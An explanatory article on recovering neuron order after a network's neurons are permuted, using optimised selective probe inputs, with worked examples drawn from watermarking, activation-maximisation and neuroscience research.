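# Identifying individual neurons in a neural network with optimised probe inputs

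## The problem of telling neurons apart after a network is reordered

An artificial neural network is a function built from many small units called neurons. Anyone with a copy of a network can reorder the neurons in a layer without changing what the network computes, and a neuron's position then no longer identifies it. Optimised probe inputs are one way to identify neurons after such a reordering. For each neuron, someone computes and stores in advance a selective probe, which is an input that makes that neuron respond strongly and the others in its layer respond weakly or not at all. They later feed the probe to the reordered network and see which neuron responds. The method comes mostly from research on watermarking, the practice of hiding an ownership mark in a trained network.

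Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. The result is the neuron's response. The most familiar activation function, ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. In a convolutional layer, the usual kind in image networks, a neuron slides a small block of weights called a filter across its input and produces a map of responses, which is one channel of the layer's output. A channel and its filter together count as one neuron.

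### Swapping two neurons

An example network has two inputs, a middle layer of three ReLU neurons A, B and C, and two output neurons D and E that add up their weighted inputs. A has the weights (1, −1), B has (1, 2) and C has (−1, 1). For the input (2, 1), the weighted sums at A, B and C are 1, 4 and −1, and ReLU turns the −1 into 0. D weights the three responses by 3, 1 and 2, which gives 3×1 + 1×4 + 2×0 = 7. E weights them by −2, 1 and 4, which gives 2.

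| | Middle responses, in order | Weights into D | D | Weights into E | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order A, B, C | 1, 4, 0 | 3, 1, 2 | 7 | −2, 1, 4 | 2 |
| A and B swapped, next layer untouched | 4, 1, 0 | 3, 1, 2 | 13 | −2, 1, 4 | −7 |
| A and B swapped, next layer's weights swapped too | 4, 1, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 7 | 1, −2, 4 | 2 |

Swapping only A and B changes the output, because D and E then apply A's weight to B's response. Swapping the matching weights in the next layer restores the output. This works for every input, not just (2, 1), because D and E add the same products in a different order.

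Let W₁ be the weight matrix of the middle layer, W₂ that of the next, φ the activation function and P a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. For an input x, the reordered network computes W₂Pᵀ φ(PW₁x). Because φ acts on each neuron separately, P can move outside it, and PᵀP is the identity, so the result is W₂ φ(W₁x), exactly what the original network computes. In practice, rounding may change the last digits. In *MeMark*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) shuffled 128 channels of a network and compensated in the following layer, which changed the network's outputs by at most 2.9 × 10⁻⁶. A layer of 128 neurons has about 4 × 10²¹⁵ possible orders, too many to find the original by trying them all.

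Interpretability researchers use the phrase "neuron identification" for a different task. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) defines it as searching a list of human-readable concepts, such as "cat" or "shiny blue feather", for the one that best matches a neuron's activity over a set of test images. Identifying neurons after a permutation means finding their original positions, for example that the neuron now in place 40 used to be in place 7. Concept labels are not enough for this, because two neurons can both match "cat", and a neuron with no describable concept still has an original position.

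### Who needs the original order

Someone who only runs the network will never notice that its neurons have been reordered. But the order matters to people who have recorded something about particular neurons by their position. *Find the Lady* (De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues, 2024) names two uses that depend on such records, integrity verification and ownership tracking through white-box watermarks.

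An owner reads a black-box watermark from a network's outputs. Permuting the neurons does not affect this watermark, because the outputs stay the same, but replacing the final layers to adapt the network to a new task can erase it. A white-box watermark is embedded in the weights or the internal responses, and reading it requires white-box access, which is the ability to inspect both.

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues proposed the standard white-box watermarking scheme in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The owner picks a convolutional layer, averages its filters into a single block of weights, and writes that block as a list w of M numbers. The secret key is a matrix X of random numbers with one row for each bit of the mark. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each entry of w by the matching entry of row j and adds up the products. The bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more,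 and 0 if it is negative. To write the mark, the owner adds a term to the training objective that pushes every sum to the correct side of zero. Uchida and colleagues embedded 256 bits this way in an image classifier whose test error was 7.97 percent with the mark and 8.04 percent without it.

Uchida's scheme averages over the marked layer's filters so that their order doesn't affect the reading. But the resulting list, w, still follows the order of the layer's input channels, which are the neurons of the previous layer. Suppose two entries of w are 0.5 and −0.2, and one row of the key holds 1 and −1 in those places and zeros elsewhere. The weighted sum is 0.7, so the bit reads 1. If the two input channels are swapped, the sum becomes −0.7 and the bit reads 0. In *A hitchhiker's guide to white-box neural network watermarking robustness*, De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023) find more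 generally that permuting the marked layer leaves Uchida's mark readable, but permuting the layer before it completely scrambles the reading. They find the reverse for a scheme that stores the mark in a layer's responses, while a scheme that records the locations of individual weights is vulnerable to both permutations.

Integrity checking has the same problem, even when no watermark is involved. An inspector checking a driving system's network for tampering might compare each neuron with the one in the same position in a trusted copy. If the neurons have been harmlessly reordered, nearly all the comparisons fail, and a neuron that was actually altered no longer stands out. The inspector therefore has to restore the original order before comparing the networks.

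### Permutation together with other changes

If permutation were the only change, an owner with a copy of the original could undo it by lookup, since every neuron's list of weights would reappear intact somewhere in the layer. Networks in circulation rarely stay intact, though. Users adapt and compress them, and a thief may damage them on purpose. De Sousa Trias and colleagues therefore ask whether the order is recoverable when permutation comes with one of four further changes:

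- Gaussian noise: a random number drawn from a bell curve is added to each weight. The strength Ω compares the noise with the spread of the layer's own weights, so at Ω = 1 the two are equally large.
- Fine-tuning: training resumes for some extra epochs (passes through the training data). The strength Θ is the ratio of extra epochs to original ones. For a network trained for 50 epochs, one more epoch is a Θ of 2 percent.
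- Quantisation: each weight is stored with fewer bits, B, and so rounded to a coarser scale.
- Magnitude pruning: the fraction T of weights closest to zero becomes exactly zero. Pruning half of (0.9, −0.05, 0.4, 0.02) leaves (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0).

The 2023 *Hitchhiker's guide* compares these changes with permutation. De Sousa Trias and colleagues put Uchida's mark into VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Every bit of the mark survived noise at Ω = 0.6, pruning of 99 percent of the marked layer's weights, and 5 percent of extra training. The whole mark also survived quantisation to two bits per weight, even though this raised the classification error to 90 percent, no better than guessing. Permutation left the error unchanged at 11.86 percent, but only 49 percent of the bits came out right, about what random guessing would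 give. An attacker who wants to keep a working network would prefer permutation, which also needs no data or training.

De Sousa Trias and colleagues score attempts to undo the reordering by the re-synchronisation success rate, Ψ, which is the percentage of neurons returned to their original position. In the three-neuron example, leaving A and B exchanged gives a Ψ of 33, because only C is in its place. A random arrangement puts one neuron in its original position on average, however large the layer, so guessing gives a Ψ of about 0.8 in a layer of 128. Ψ has to be read alongside the network's task error, because a perfect Ψ is of little use to an owner if the network no longer works.

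Noise, fine-tuning and quantisation leave few weights exactly as they were, and pruning can set most of a neuron's weights to zero. The remaining option is to find the altered neuron most similar to the original, by comparing either their weights or their responses to chosen inputs.

### Do recent watermarks still depend on neuron order?

Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* that mainstream verifiers still read parameters by index, and that most schemes advertised as robust assume the owner can locate the marked weights. They have some stake in this claim, because their paper proposes a defence against a wider family of attacks, in which the attacker also inserts dummy neurons. However, individual designs support the claim.

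*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, AAAI 2026) presents NeuralMark, a watermarking method that flattens part of a network into a list of weights. The watermark, a string of zeros and ones, is used to select weights by their position in the list. The threat model covers forged marks, overwriting, fine-tuning and pruning, but not permutation. The construction suggests that permutation would do harm, because reordering the list puts different weights in the selected positions.

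Riaño and colleagues designed MeMark for spiking networks, whose neurons build up a charge over time and fire when it reaches a threshold. Its key lists particular neurons by layer, index and time step. They embedded one 64-bit key in each of 20 copies of a spiking language model with 215 million parameters, and counted a key as verified if at least 51 bits matched. All 20 keys passed after fine-tuning and again after 90 percent pruning. None passed after a channel permutation, when an average of 32.6 bits matched, compared with 32 expected by chance. Once they had paired the shuffled channels with the originals by comparing responses, all 20 keys passed again with the same average as before the permutation, which showed that the permutation had not erased anything.

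At least one paper claims the contrary. *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (2025) describes a mark stored in certain frequency components of a layer's filters, and reports 100 percent detection after a random permutation in AlexNet classifiers trained on four image collections. The experiment shuffled the filters of the marked module itself. Uchida's averaged mark also survives that, so the result doesn't show whether the new mark would survive a reordering of the preceding layer.

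### Are the neurons distinguishable at all?

Restoring the order requires each neuron to differ detectably from its neighbours, which isn't guaranteed. Trained networks contain a good deal of redundancy, and some training methods encourage it. De Sousa Trias and colleagues distinguish two situations in which two neurons respond identically to the same data.

If the two neurons have identical weights, they are the same function, and swapping them does not change the network's output. De Sousa Trias and colleagues conclude that their order does not matter, but it can matter for a watermark in the next layer. That layer may attach different weights to the two neurons, so a scheme like Uchida's would read different numbers if they were restored in the wrong order.

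Two neurons may also have different weights and agree only on the data at hand. To see whether this happens, De Sousa Trias and colleagues looked at one convolutional layer in the middle of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. They compared neurons by cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. They picked two neurons whose non-zero responses had a similarity of 1. The neurons' responses were less similar before the activation function, and their weights had a similarity of −0.02. Because this is a single pair chosen for its matching responses, it shows that such neurons exist but not how common they are.

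ReLU can make two different neurons respond identically to a set of inputs. Suppose neuron F has the weights (1, 0) and neuron G has the weights (0, 1). For the inputs (2, 2), (−1, −3) and (3, 3), F computes the sums 2, −1 and 3, while G computes 2, −3 and 3. ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so both neurons respond with 2, 0 and 3, and these inputs cannot distinguish them. The input (2, 0) can, because F responds with 2 and G with 0. A collection of ordinary images may contain no input that separates a given pair of neurons, which is a reason to compute one.

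## Finding an input that excites one neuron and quiets the others

The search for a selective probe builds on activation maximisation, a technique that Erhan, Bengio and colleagues described in 2009 in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the input to find out what a particular neuron responds to. The process usually starts from an image of random noise. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's response, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the response, and repeats both steps until the response stops growing. The list of per-pixel effects is called the gradient, and the procedure is called gradient ascent. Backpropagation, which computes gradients for the weights during training, also computes this gradient for the input.

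*Fast gradient-free activation maximization for neurons in spiking neural networks* (Pospelov, Chertkov and colleagues, 2024) defines the optimised input as the input x, from a set S of allowed inputs, that excites neuron i most. This definition doesn't include the responses of other neurons, so x may excite a similar neuron just as much, or more.

Suppose a layer contains a neuron H with weights (2, 1) and a neuron K with weights (3, 1). The inputs go directly into this layer, and their length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) may be at most 3.16. The gradient of H's weighted sum is H's list of weights, so gradient ascent ends at the longest allowed input in that direction, (2.83, 1.41). H responds to this input with 7.07 but K responds with 9.90, so anyone who later used it to look for H would pick K.

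The input (−1, 3) has the same length and produces a response of only 1 in H, so it is a poor result for activation maximisation. But K's weighted sum is 0, so only H responds.

### Penalising the other neurons

To find inputs like (−1, 3), the search needs a score that includes the responses of the other neurons in the layer. For each neuron, De Sousa Trias and colleagues learn an input that maximises that neuron's response while minimising the responses of all the others. The body of their paper gives no formula, step size, number of steps or limit on the input, so a reader can't tell how they balanced the two aims.

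There are several ways to turn the description into a formula. Let t be the target neuron's response to an input and r₁, …, rₙ the responses of the other neurons in its layer, its rivals. Three possible scores are:

- the target minus a weighted sum of the rivals: t − λ(r₁ + … + rₙ)
- the target minus the strongest rival: t − max(r₁, …, rₙ)
- the log-softmax of the target: log[exp(t/τ) / mean(exp(t/τ), exp(r₁/τ), …, exp(rₙ/τ))]

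The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and the temperature τ sets how much the most active rivals dominate it. The table compares the scores of three inputs, X, Y and Z, in a layer with one target neuron and three rivals.

| Input | Target | Rivals | Weighted sum, λ = 1 | Strongest rival | Log-softmax, τ = 1 | Log-softmax, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 5, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.07 | 1.26 |
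| Y | 4 | 2, 2, 2 | −2 | 2 | 1.05 | 1.33 |
| Z | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum is high when the whole layer is quiet. Y singles out the target more clearly than X does, but it scores below Z, which silences every neuron, including the target. The problem grows with the width of the layer. Among 128 neurons, a response of 0.05 from each of the 127 rivals adds up to 6.35 and outweighs a target response of 5. Gradient ascent can then improve the score by lowering the rivals' responses without ever raising the target's. Dividing the rivals' total by their number removes this problem but barely penalises a single rival that responds strongly. If the target responds with 5, one rival with 6 and the other 126 with 0, the score is 4.95, close to the best possible for that target response, even though the probe excites the wrong neuron most.

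The margin is the target neuron's response to its probe minus the response of its strongest rival, the other neuron in the layer that responds most. A positive margin means that the probe identifies its neuron, so this score measures exactly what identification requires. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, apply the same subtraction for a different purpose, to a language model's scores for possible next tokens (words or parts of words). The drawback is that each step of the search acts to lower only one rival's response. Once that response drops below another rival's, the next step acts on the new strongest rival instead, and the search can alternate between them.

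The result also depends on whether the score uses the neurons' weighted sums or their responses after ReLU. For the input (−3.16, 0), H's sum is −6.32 and K's is −9.49. The difference of 3.16 is better than the 1 that (−1, 3) achieves, but ReLU turns both sums into 0, so neither neuron responds. Scoring the responses after ReLU rules out such inputs, but a silent neuron has a gradient of zero, so if the target starts silent, the gradient doesn't show how to make it respond. One remedy is to use the target's sum before ReLU and the rivals' responses after it. In the example, this score is highest at (−1, 3).

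The log-softmax takes every other neuron in the layer into account and gives the strongest responses the most weight. *Most Discriminative Stimuli for Functional Cell Type Clustering* (Burg, Zenkel and colleagues, 2024) uses it to find videos and images that excite one group of visual neurons and suppress the other groups. At a high temperature, the score behaves like the target's response minus the layer's average. At a low temperature, it depends almost entirely on the strongest response in the layer. In the table, X is slightly ahead at τ = 1, while Y, which has the larger margin, is ahead at τ = 0.5. Burg and colleagues chose a temperature of 1.6 and found that the final result changed little over a broad range around it.

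Adding the same amount to every response leaves the log-softmax unchanged. If it is applied to sums before ReLU, a target at 2 with its rivals at 0 therefore scores the same as a target at 0 with its rivals at −2, even though the target is silent in the second case. The score also cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of neurons, which is 1.39 for the four in the table. Once the target leads by several times τ, the score is close to this limit and the gradient is close to zero, so the search stops widening the margin. This is a disadvantage if the owner wants spare margin in case the network changes later. A higher temperature delays the effect.

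Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2018), in *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis*, use a milder penalty. They try to hold the other neurons at a baseline, their response to random noise, rather than push them as low as possible.

### The search, step by step

With a score chosen, the search for a layer's probes runs as follows.

1. Freeze the network's weights and choose a target neuron. In a convolutional layer, reduce each neuron's map of responses to one number, such as its average or its largest value.
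2. Fill the input with random noise.
3. Run the input through the network, record the response of every neuron in the layer and compute the score.
4. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to the input, multiply it by a step size and add it to the input.
5. Bring the input back within its permitted length and range.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the score stops improving or the search reaches a set number of steps.
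7. Start again from different noise a few times and keep the best result, because gradient ascent can get stuck at an input that is only better than its immediate surroundings.
8. Do the same for every other neuron in the layer, then feed all the finished probes to the layer and tabulate every neuron's response to every probe.

Step 5 is necessary because the score could otherwise grow forever without the probe becoming more selective. In a ReLU layer without constant terms, doubling the input doubles every response and so doubles the margin. A limit on the input's length prevents this growth, and a limit on each entry keeps an image within the range of brightness that the network, or a screen, can handle.

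The right settings vary widely. For images aimed at neurons in a monkey's visual cortex, Burg and colleagues used a step size of 20, blurred the gradient slightly before each step and rescaled the image to a length of 35 afterwards. They allowed up to 666 steps but stopped early if a running average of the score had not improved for 100 steps. For short videos aimed at cells in a mouse's retina, they took ten steps with a step size of 100, rescaled every frame to a length of 30 and clipped the pixels to what their projector could display. A third search, for marmoset cells, used a step size of 4 and ran for up to 10,000 steps. Anyone reproducing the probes of De Sousa Trias and colleagues from the description alone would have to find such settings by trial and error.

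The final table shows whether the search has worked. In the three-neuron layer from the earlier example, A has the weights (1, −1), B has (1, 2) and C has (−1, 1). With a maximum length of 2.24, the largest possible margins come from these probes:

| Probe | Response of A | Response of B | Response of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| For A: (1.58, −1.58) | 3.16 | 0 | 0 |
| For B: (1.58, 1.58) | 0 | 4.74 | 0 |
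| For C: (−2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Plain activation maximisation would have produced the input (−1.58, 1.58) for C, to which C responds with 3.16 and B with 1.58. The penalty lowers C's response by about 5 percent and reduces B's to zero.

To find the neuron that responds most strongly to a given probe, the owner reads across that probe's row in the table. If the largest entry belongs to the wrong neuron, the owner knows the probe has failed before anyone relies on it. The owner can also read down the columns and match each neuron to the probe that excites it most, which is how Burg and colleagues sort their cells. This method compares a neuron only with itself, so it is less sensitive to neurons like K that respond strongly to almost everything, but it requires all the probes. If two probes point to the same neuron, or two neurons to the same probe, the owner can look for the one-to-one assignment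 with the highest total response.

### Feeding the probe into the layer or into the network

De Sousa Trias and colleagues feed their probes directly into the layer under test. Such a layer-input probe has one entry for each neuron of the previous layer, or one map for each neuron in a convolutional layer. A network-input probe enters at the network's first layer, like an ordinary image, and passes through every layer before the one under test.

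A layer-input probe is easier to compute because the gradient passes through a single layer of weights. Changes to earlier layers do not affect it unless they reorder the previous layer's neurons. The probe's entries follow the order of those neurons, so a permutation sends them to the wrong weights. Swapping the two inputs of the layer containing A, B and C changes A's weights to (−1, 1), B's to (2, 1) and C's to (1, −1). The probe for C, (−2, 1), now gets a response of 3 from A and none from C. An owner with layer-input probes therefore has to restore the layers in sequence, starting from the first, whose inputs are pixels in a known order.

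Network-input probes don't have this problem, because reordering the neurons within a layer doesn't change how later neurons respond to an image, so the owner can test the layers in any order. But changing the weights in any earlier layer can alter what reaches the neuron under test.

The two kinds of probe also differ in the inputs they can produce at the layer under test. If the previous layer uses ReLU, its outputs are never negative. K's sum is then always at least as large as H's, because 3 times the first input is at least 2 times that input. No image can therefore make H respond more strongly than K, but the layer-input probe (−1, 3) can. The layer would never receive (−1, 3) in normal use, but the probe can still identify the neuron if the owner can feed it in directly.

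### Searching without gradients

Gradient ascent needs a network whose responses change smoothly with the input. Spiking networks, such as those MeMark is designed to mark, lack this property because their neurons fire only at a threshold. The slope of a neuron's output is zero everywhere except at that threshold, where it is undefined. Training methods for these networks work around this by replacing the jump with a smooth curve. No gradient is available for a living neuron.

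Estimating the gradient by slightly changing each entry of the input and observing the effect would require at least one trial per entry at every step, or at least 3,072 trials for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Pospelov and colleagues add that the estimates become unreliable when measurements are noisy or the response changes abruptly from one input to the next.

Gradient-free methods use only the score. Evolutionary algorithms, for instance, try a batch of inputs, keep the best and make new variants of them. Pospelov and colleagues cite a comparison of 15 gradient-free methods in which one evolutionary algorithm, Covariance Matrix Adaptation, beat most of the others on both artificial and living neurons. Their own method searches the settings of an image generator instead of individual pixels. It treats the neuron's responses to all combinations of settings as a table and approximates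 that table with a chain of much smaller ones, so it needs to test only a small fraction of the combinations. They report that it converged better than optimisers from a standard software library on a spiking image classifier.

They maximised the response of one neuron and did not penalise the others. However, a gradient-free search can also use a selective score, since it only needs each input's score. The owner of an ordinary network has the weights and can compute exact gradients, so there is little reason to use a gradient-free search.

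### Text probes for language models

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Ordinary gradient ascent relies on small changes to the input, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, so it does not apply to text, where a token can only be swapped for another. Thompson and colleagues adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a method for finding text that gets chatbots to give objectionable answers. The method uses the gradient as a rough guide to which token swaps might help, then tests a selection of them on the model.

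The Evolutionary Prompt Optimization algorithm starts with eight random prompts of 12 tokens each. In each round, it uses the gradient to shortlist 512 promising replacement tokens for every position in each prompt. It then makes 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token replaced, and runs all 256 through the model. The best variants become the next eight prompts. A search takes 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, the algorithm discards all but one prompt and continues from there, which helps it escape dead ends.

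Thompson and colleagues wanted readable prompts, so they subtract a penalty for improbable text from the neuron's response. Each of the eight places in the population has a penalty of a different strength, so the prompts range from fluent to garbled. The more fluent prompts excited the neuron less. In Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, the response of one neuron in layer 2 was 2.59 to a fairly natural fragment that ends in "other discoursing agencies. In Chap" and 6.71 to a nearly meaningless string. An owner who only wants to find a neuron again doesn't need fluent prompts and could drop the penalty.

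The search's results depended heavily on its starting point. Thompson and colleagues ran the search 60 times on one neuron in layer 10, and the highest response of a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2. A single run, which takes about 200 seconds on one graphics card, can therefore produce a probe far weaker than the best one possible. This neuron responds to "for example" and "i.e.", and the search produced combinations of such phrases, along with misspellings like "exmaple", that would be hard to find in a text collection. Computed prompts produced responses 1 to 1.5 higher than the strongest examples of similar fluency among 500 million tokens of training text.

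The searches on neurons maximise one neuron's response and ignore the rest of its layer, so these prompts are not selective probes, and the searches don't show how many other neurons respond to the same text. Thompson and colleagues subtract the strongest rival's score only in their experiments on next-token prediction. For the target "dog", they banned that word from the prompt because the search otherwise tended to repeat it. With the most fluent resulting prompt, "dog" scored 1.58 points below the leading alternative, and with the least fluent it scored 4.62 points above. The strongest-rival score thus works with token swaps, at least for a model's outputs. The method requires only that gradients can be computed with respect to the tokens, so neuron responses could replace the output scores.

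An owner with white-box access may be able to feed a probe directly into a layer instead of using text. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and its layers work on such lists. A layer-input probe is one of these lists, and ordinary gradient ascent can adjust it. In earlier attempts to optimise the numbers, the neuron's response could drop sharply when researchers converted the result back into the nearest tokens. A layer-input probe avoids this problem because it doesn't have to be converted into text.

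### Tests of selectivity on biological neurons

The most detailed measurements of selective inputs come from neuroscience. Researchers train an artificial network to predict how particular brain cells respond to images, then optimise an image using the network in place of the brain. These experiments do not test re-synchronisation, because the order of the neurons was never lost.

Bashivan and colleagues recorded from 75 sites in area V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex, in two macaques, without assuming that each electrode picked up just one neuron. The monkeys looked at 640 images of objects on unrelated backgrounds, and the researchers fitted a model of each site's responses on top of AlexNet, an image classifier. They then used 700 steps of gradient-based optimisation, starting from noise, to compute two kinds of image. The first was meant only to excite the target site as much as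 possible, and the second to excite the target while holding all the other recorded sites at baseline, a state they call "one hot". They showed the monkeys these images on later days. The table adds up their results for the 62 sites that responded reliably across days.

| Outcome | Excite the target only | Excite the target, others at baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The search found no usable image | 3 | 21 |
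| The target exceeded 95 percent of its maximum for the 640 images | 54 | 33 |
| The target exceeded that maximum | 41 | 19 |

The design explains part of the gap, because each site had five chances with the first kind of image and only one with the second. But the search itself also failed seven times as often when it had to keep the other sites quiet. As with H and K, suppressing the other sites may require an input that excites the target much less.

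Bashivan and colleagues report that the second kind of image generally reduced activity at the other sites while the target's response remained high. They illustrate this with examples but give no average over all sites. They conclude that they could control sites with overlapping fields of view independently to some extent, but not perfectly. *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, 2019), the later journal article, also calls the control unprecedented but "not yet perfect".

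Burg and colleagues argue that exciting one neuron and suppressing all others is often impossible in practice, because the brain contains many neurons of the same type that respond in nearly the same way. Redundant neurons in an artificial layer could cause the same problem. To avoid it, Burg and colleagues look for stimuli that single out a whole type of cell. Since they don't know the types in advance, they start with random groups and compute a stimulus for each group with the log-softmax score, using each group's average response. They then move each cell to the group whose stimulus excites it most, and repeat both steps until no cell moves.

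The stimuli were computed on 80 percent of the cells in the mouse and macaque data and tested on the rest. All the responses came from network models, so these results describe predicted activity, not measurements from living cells. The procedure sorted 1,030 neurons from macaque V4 into 12 groups, and in the test set each group responded most strongly to its own image. The strongest competing image produced 38 to 69 percent of that response, depending on the group. Separate runs did not always group the neurons the same way. Two V4 runs scored 0.53 on an index of agreement where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means chance agreement.

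Selectivity can also be lopsided. In data from 167 marmoset retina cells, the group that responds slowly to darkening reached 81 percent of its best response when the model received the stimulus for the fast group. The fast group reached only 7 percent of its best response when the model received the stimulus for the slow group.

One of Burg and colleagues' simulations comes closer to identification, because it uses stored stimuli to sort cells that weren't used to compute them. The data came from 2,448 cells in mouse retinas, which the procedure had sorted into seven groups. They added realistic noise to the model's responses, presented the seven stimuli repeatedly and assigned each test cell to the group whose stimulus excited it most. After nine repetitions, or 1 minute 45 seconds of viewing, the assignments were more accurate than those of a conventional method, which classified 73.5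 percent of the cells correctly and took 2 minutes 12 seconds. The simulation identifies only a cell's group, but an owner undoing a permutation has to tell apart the individual neurons within each group.

Some cells have no single stimulus that excites them alone. For example, certain cells in the retina respond to both brightening and darkening, so each stimulus that excites them also excites cells that respond to only one of the two. In a follow-up experiment, Burg and colleagues computed two stimuli per group and multiplied the responses, which gives a high score only to cells that respond to both stimuli. One group then consisted mainly of cells that respond to both brightening and darkening, and its two stimuli showed opposite changes in ultraviolet light. The same approach could help identify an artificial neuron when every input that excites it also excites some other neuron, provided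 that no single other neuron responds to both inputs in the pair.

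## When such an input exists and how much change it tolerates

Some neurons have no selective probe because of how the layer's weight vectors (each neuron's list of weights) are arranged. De Sousa Trias and colleagues report learning an input that activates each target neuron, but they do not work out when such an input exists. For a single layer without biases (constants added to the weighted sums), standard linear algebra gives the answer. The conditions and tolerance bounds below are derived from it, not taken from the watermarking papers.

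Let w be the target's weight vector, w₁, …, wₙ the vectors of its rivals and x the input. The target's weighted sum is then the inner product w·x. The condition depends on how selective the probe has to be:

| What the probe must do | It exists unless w equals | Name of that set | Best value for an input of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make every rival's sum exactly zero | some combination of the rivals' vectors | span | response = distance from w to the span |
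| Silence every rival after ReLU | a combination with no negative coefficients | cone | response = distance from w to the cone |
| Make the target's sum the largest | a combination with no negative coefficients, which add up to 1 | convex hull | margin = distance from w to the hull |

The span contains the cone and the cone contains the hull, so a neuron that meets a stricter condition also meets the looser ones.

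**Exact zeros.** An input can give every rival neuron a sum of zero and the target a nonzero sum only if the target's weight vector w lies outside the span of the rivals' weight vectors. If w = 2w₁ − w₂, for example, the target's sum is twice the first rival's sum minus the second's, so it is zero whenever theirs are. If w lies outside the span, it splits into a part inside the span and a remainder perpendicular to it. This remainder is the probe, and it gives every rival a sum of zero and the target a sum equal to the square of the remainder's length. With the rivals' weight vectors as the rows of a matrix R, the probe is x = (I − R⁺R)w, where R⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of R. If all the layer's weight vectors are linearly independent, one calculation produces every probe. With those vectors as the rows of W, the columns of W⁺ = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹ satisfy WW⁺ = I, so column i produces a sum of 1 in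 neuron i and 0 in all the others.

Linear independence requires at least as many inputs per neuron as there are neurons in the layer. The VGG-16 layer that De Sousa Trias and colleagues use as their example meets this requirement, with 512 neurons and 2,304 weights per neuron. The same network's first layer has 64 neurons with only 27 weights each, so the other neurons' weight vectors will normally span the whole space, leaving no neuron with an exact-zero probe. In a convolutional layer, these counts apply to a single position in the response map. Making the other neurons' responses zero across the whole map is harder because, in the 512-neuron layer, each extra position adds 511 equations but only about 256 input entries to solve them with.

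With ReLU, a rival is silent whenever its sum is zero or less. If the target's vector w is a combination of the rivals' vectors without negative coefficients, any input that silences all the rivals also silences the target. These combinations form a cone, and if w is outside it, Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem on linear inequalities, guarantees that some input excites the target and no rival. The owner can compute such an input by finding the point in the cone nearest to w and subtracting it from w.

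**The largest response.** If w is an average of the rivals' vectors, the target's sum is the same average of the rivals' sums, and an average can't exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. Outside the hull, a winning input exists. Pappalardo (2026), in *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs*, states the best margin as a formula for the output layer of a language model, where each token has a weight vector and the token with the largest sum comes next in the text. In the notation used here it reads

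d = max over ‖x‖ ≤ 1 of min over j of (w − wⱼ)·x,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x and d is the distance from w to the hull.

For a hidden ReLU layer, the condition needs one correction, because the target's sum can be the largest and still be negative. Adding the zero vector to the list of rivals fixes this, since the target's sum must then also exceed zero. The probes for A, B and C in the earlier table reach exactly this limit. For C, the distance to the hull of A, B and the zero vector is 1.34, and an input of length 2.24 gives a margin of 3.

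A layer-input probe is also easier to find than the general procedure suggests. If the score is the target's sum minus the strongest rival's response after ReLU, it is a concave function of the input, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck on a minor peak. Restarts from different noise are necessary only when the probe has to pass through earlier layers.

### A neuron that cannot fire alone

Consider a layer with two inputs and three neurons, whose weight vectors are w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (1, 1). Before ReLU, neuron 3's response is the sum of the responses of neurons 1 and 2.

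| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Neurons 1 and 2 can each fire alone. Neuron 3 can't, because w₃ = w₁ + w₂ lies in the cone of the other two weight vectors. If neither w₁·x nor w₂·x is positive, their sum isn't either. But neuron 3 can still respond most strongly, because w₃ is outside their convex hull, the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The input (1, 1) gives it a margin of 1, so it is a good probe for an owner who only needs neuron 3 to have the largest response and doesn't need the other neurons to be silent.

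Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023), in *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, study the same geometry in classifiers that can attach several labels to one input. A label is on when its weighted sum is positive, so switching on one label by itself is the same problem as making one neuron fire alone. They use a formula that Thomas Cover published in 1965. If no d of the N weight vectors are linearly dependent, the number of on/off combinations that some input can produce is

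2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For three neurons and two inputs this gives 6 of the 8 combinations. The two missing ones in the example are neuron 3 firing alone and neurons 1 and 2 firing without it.

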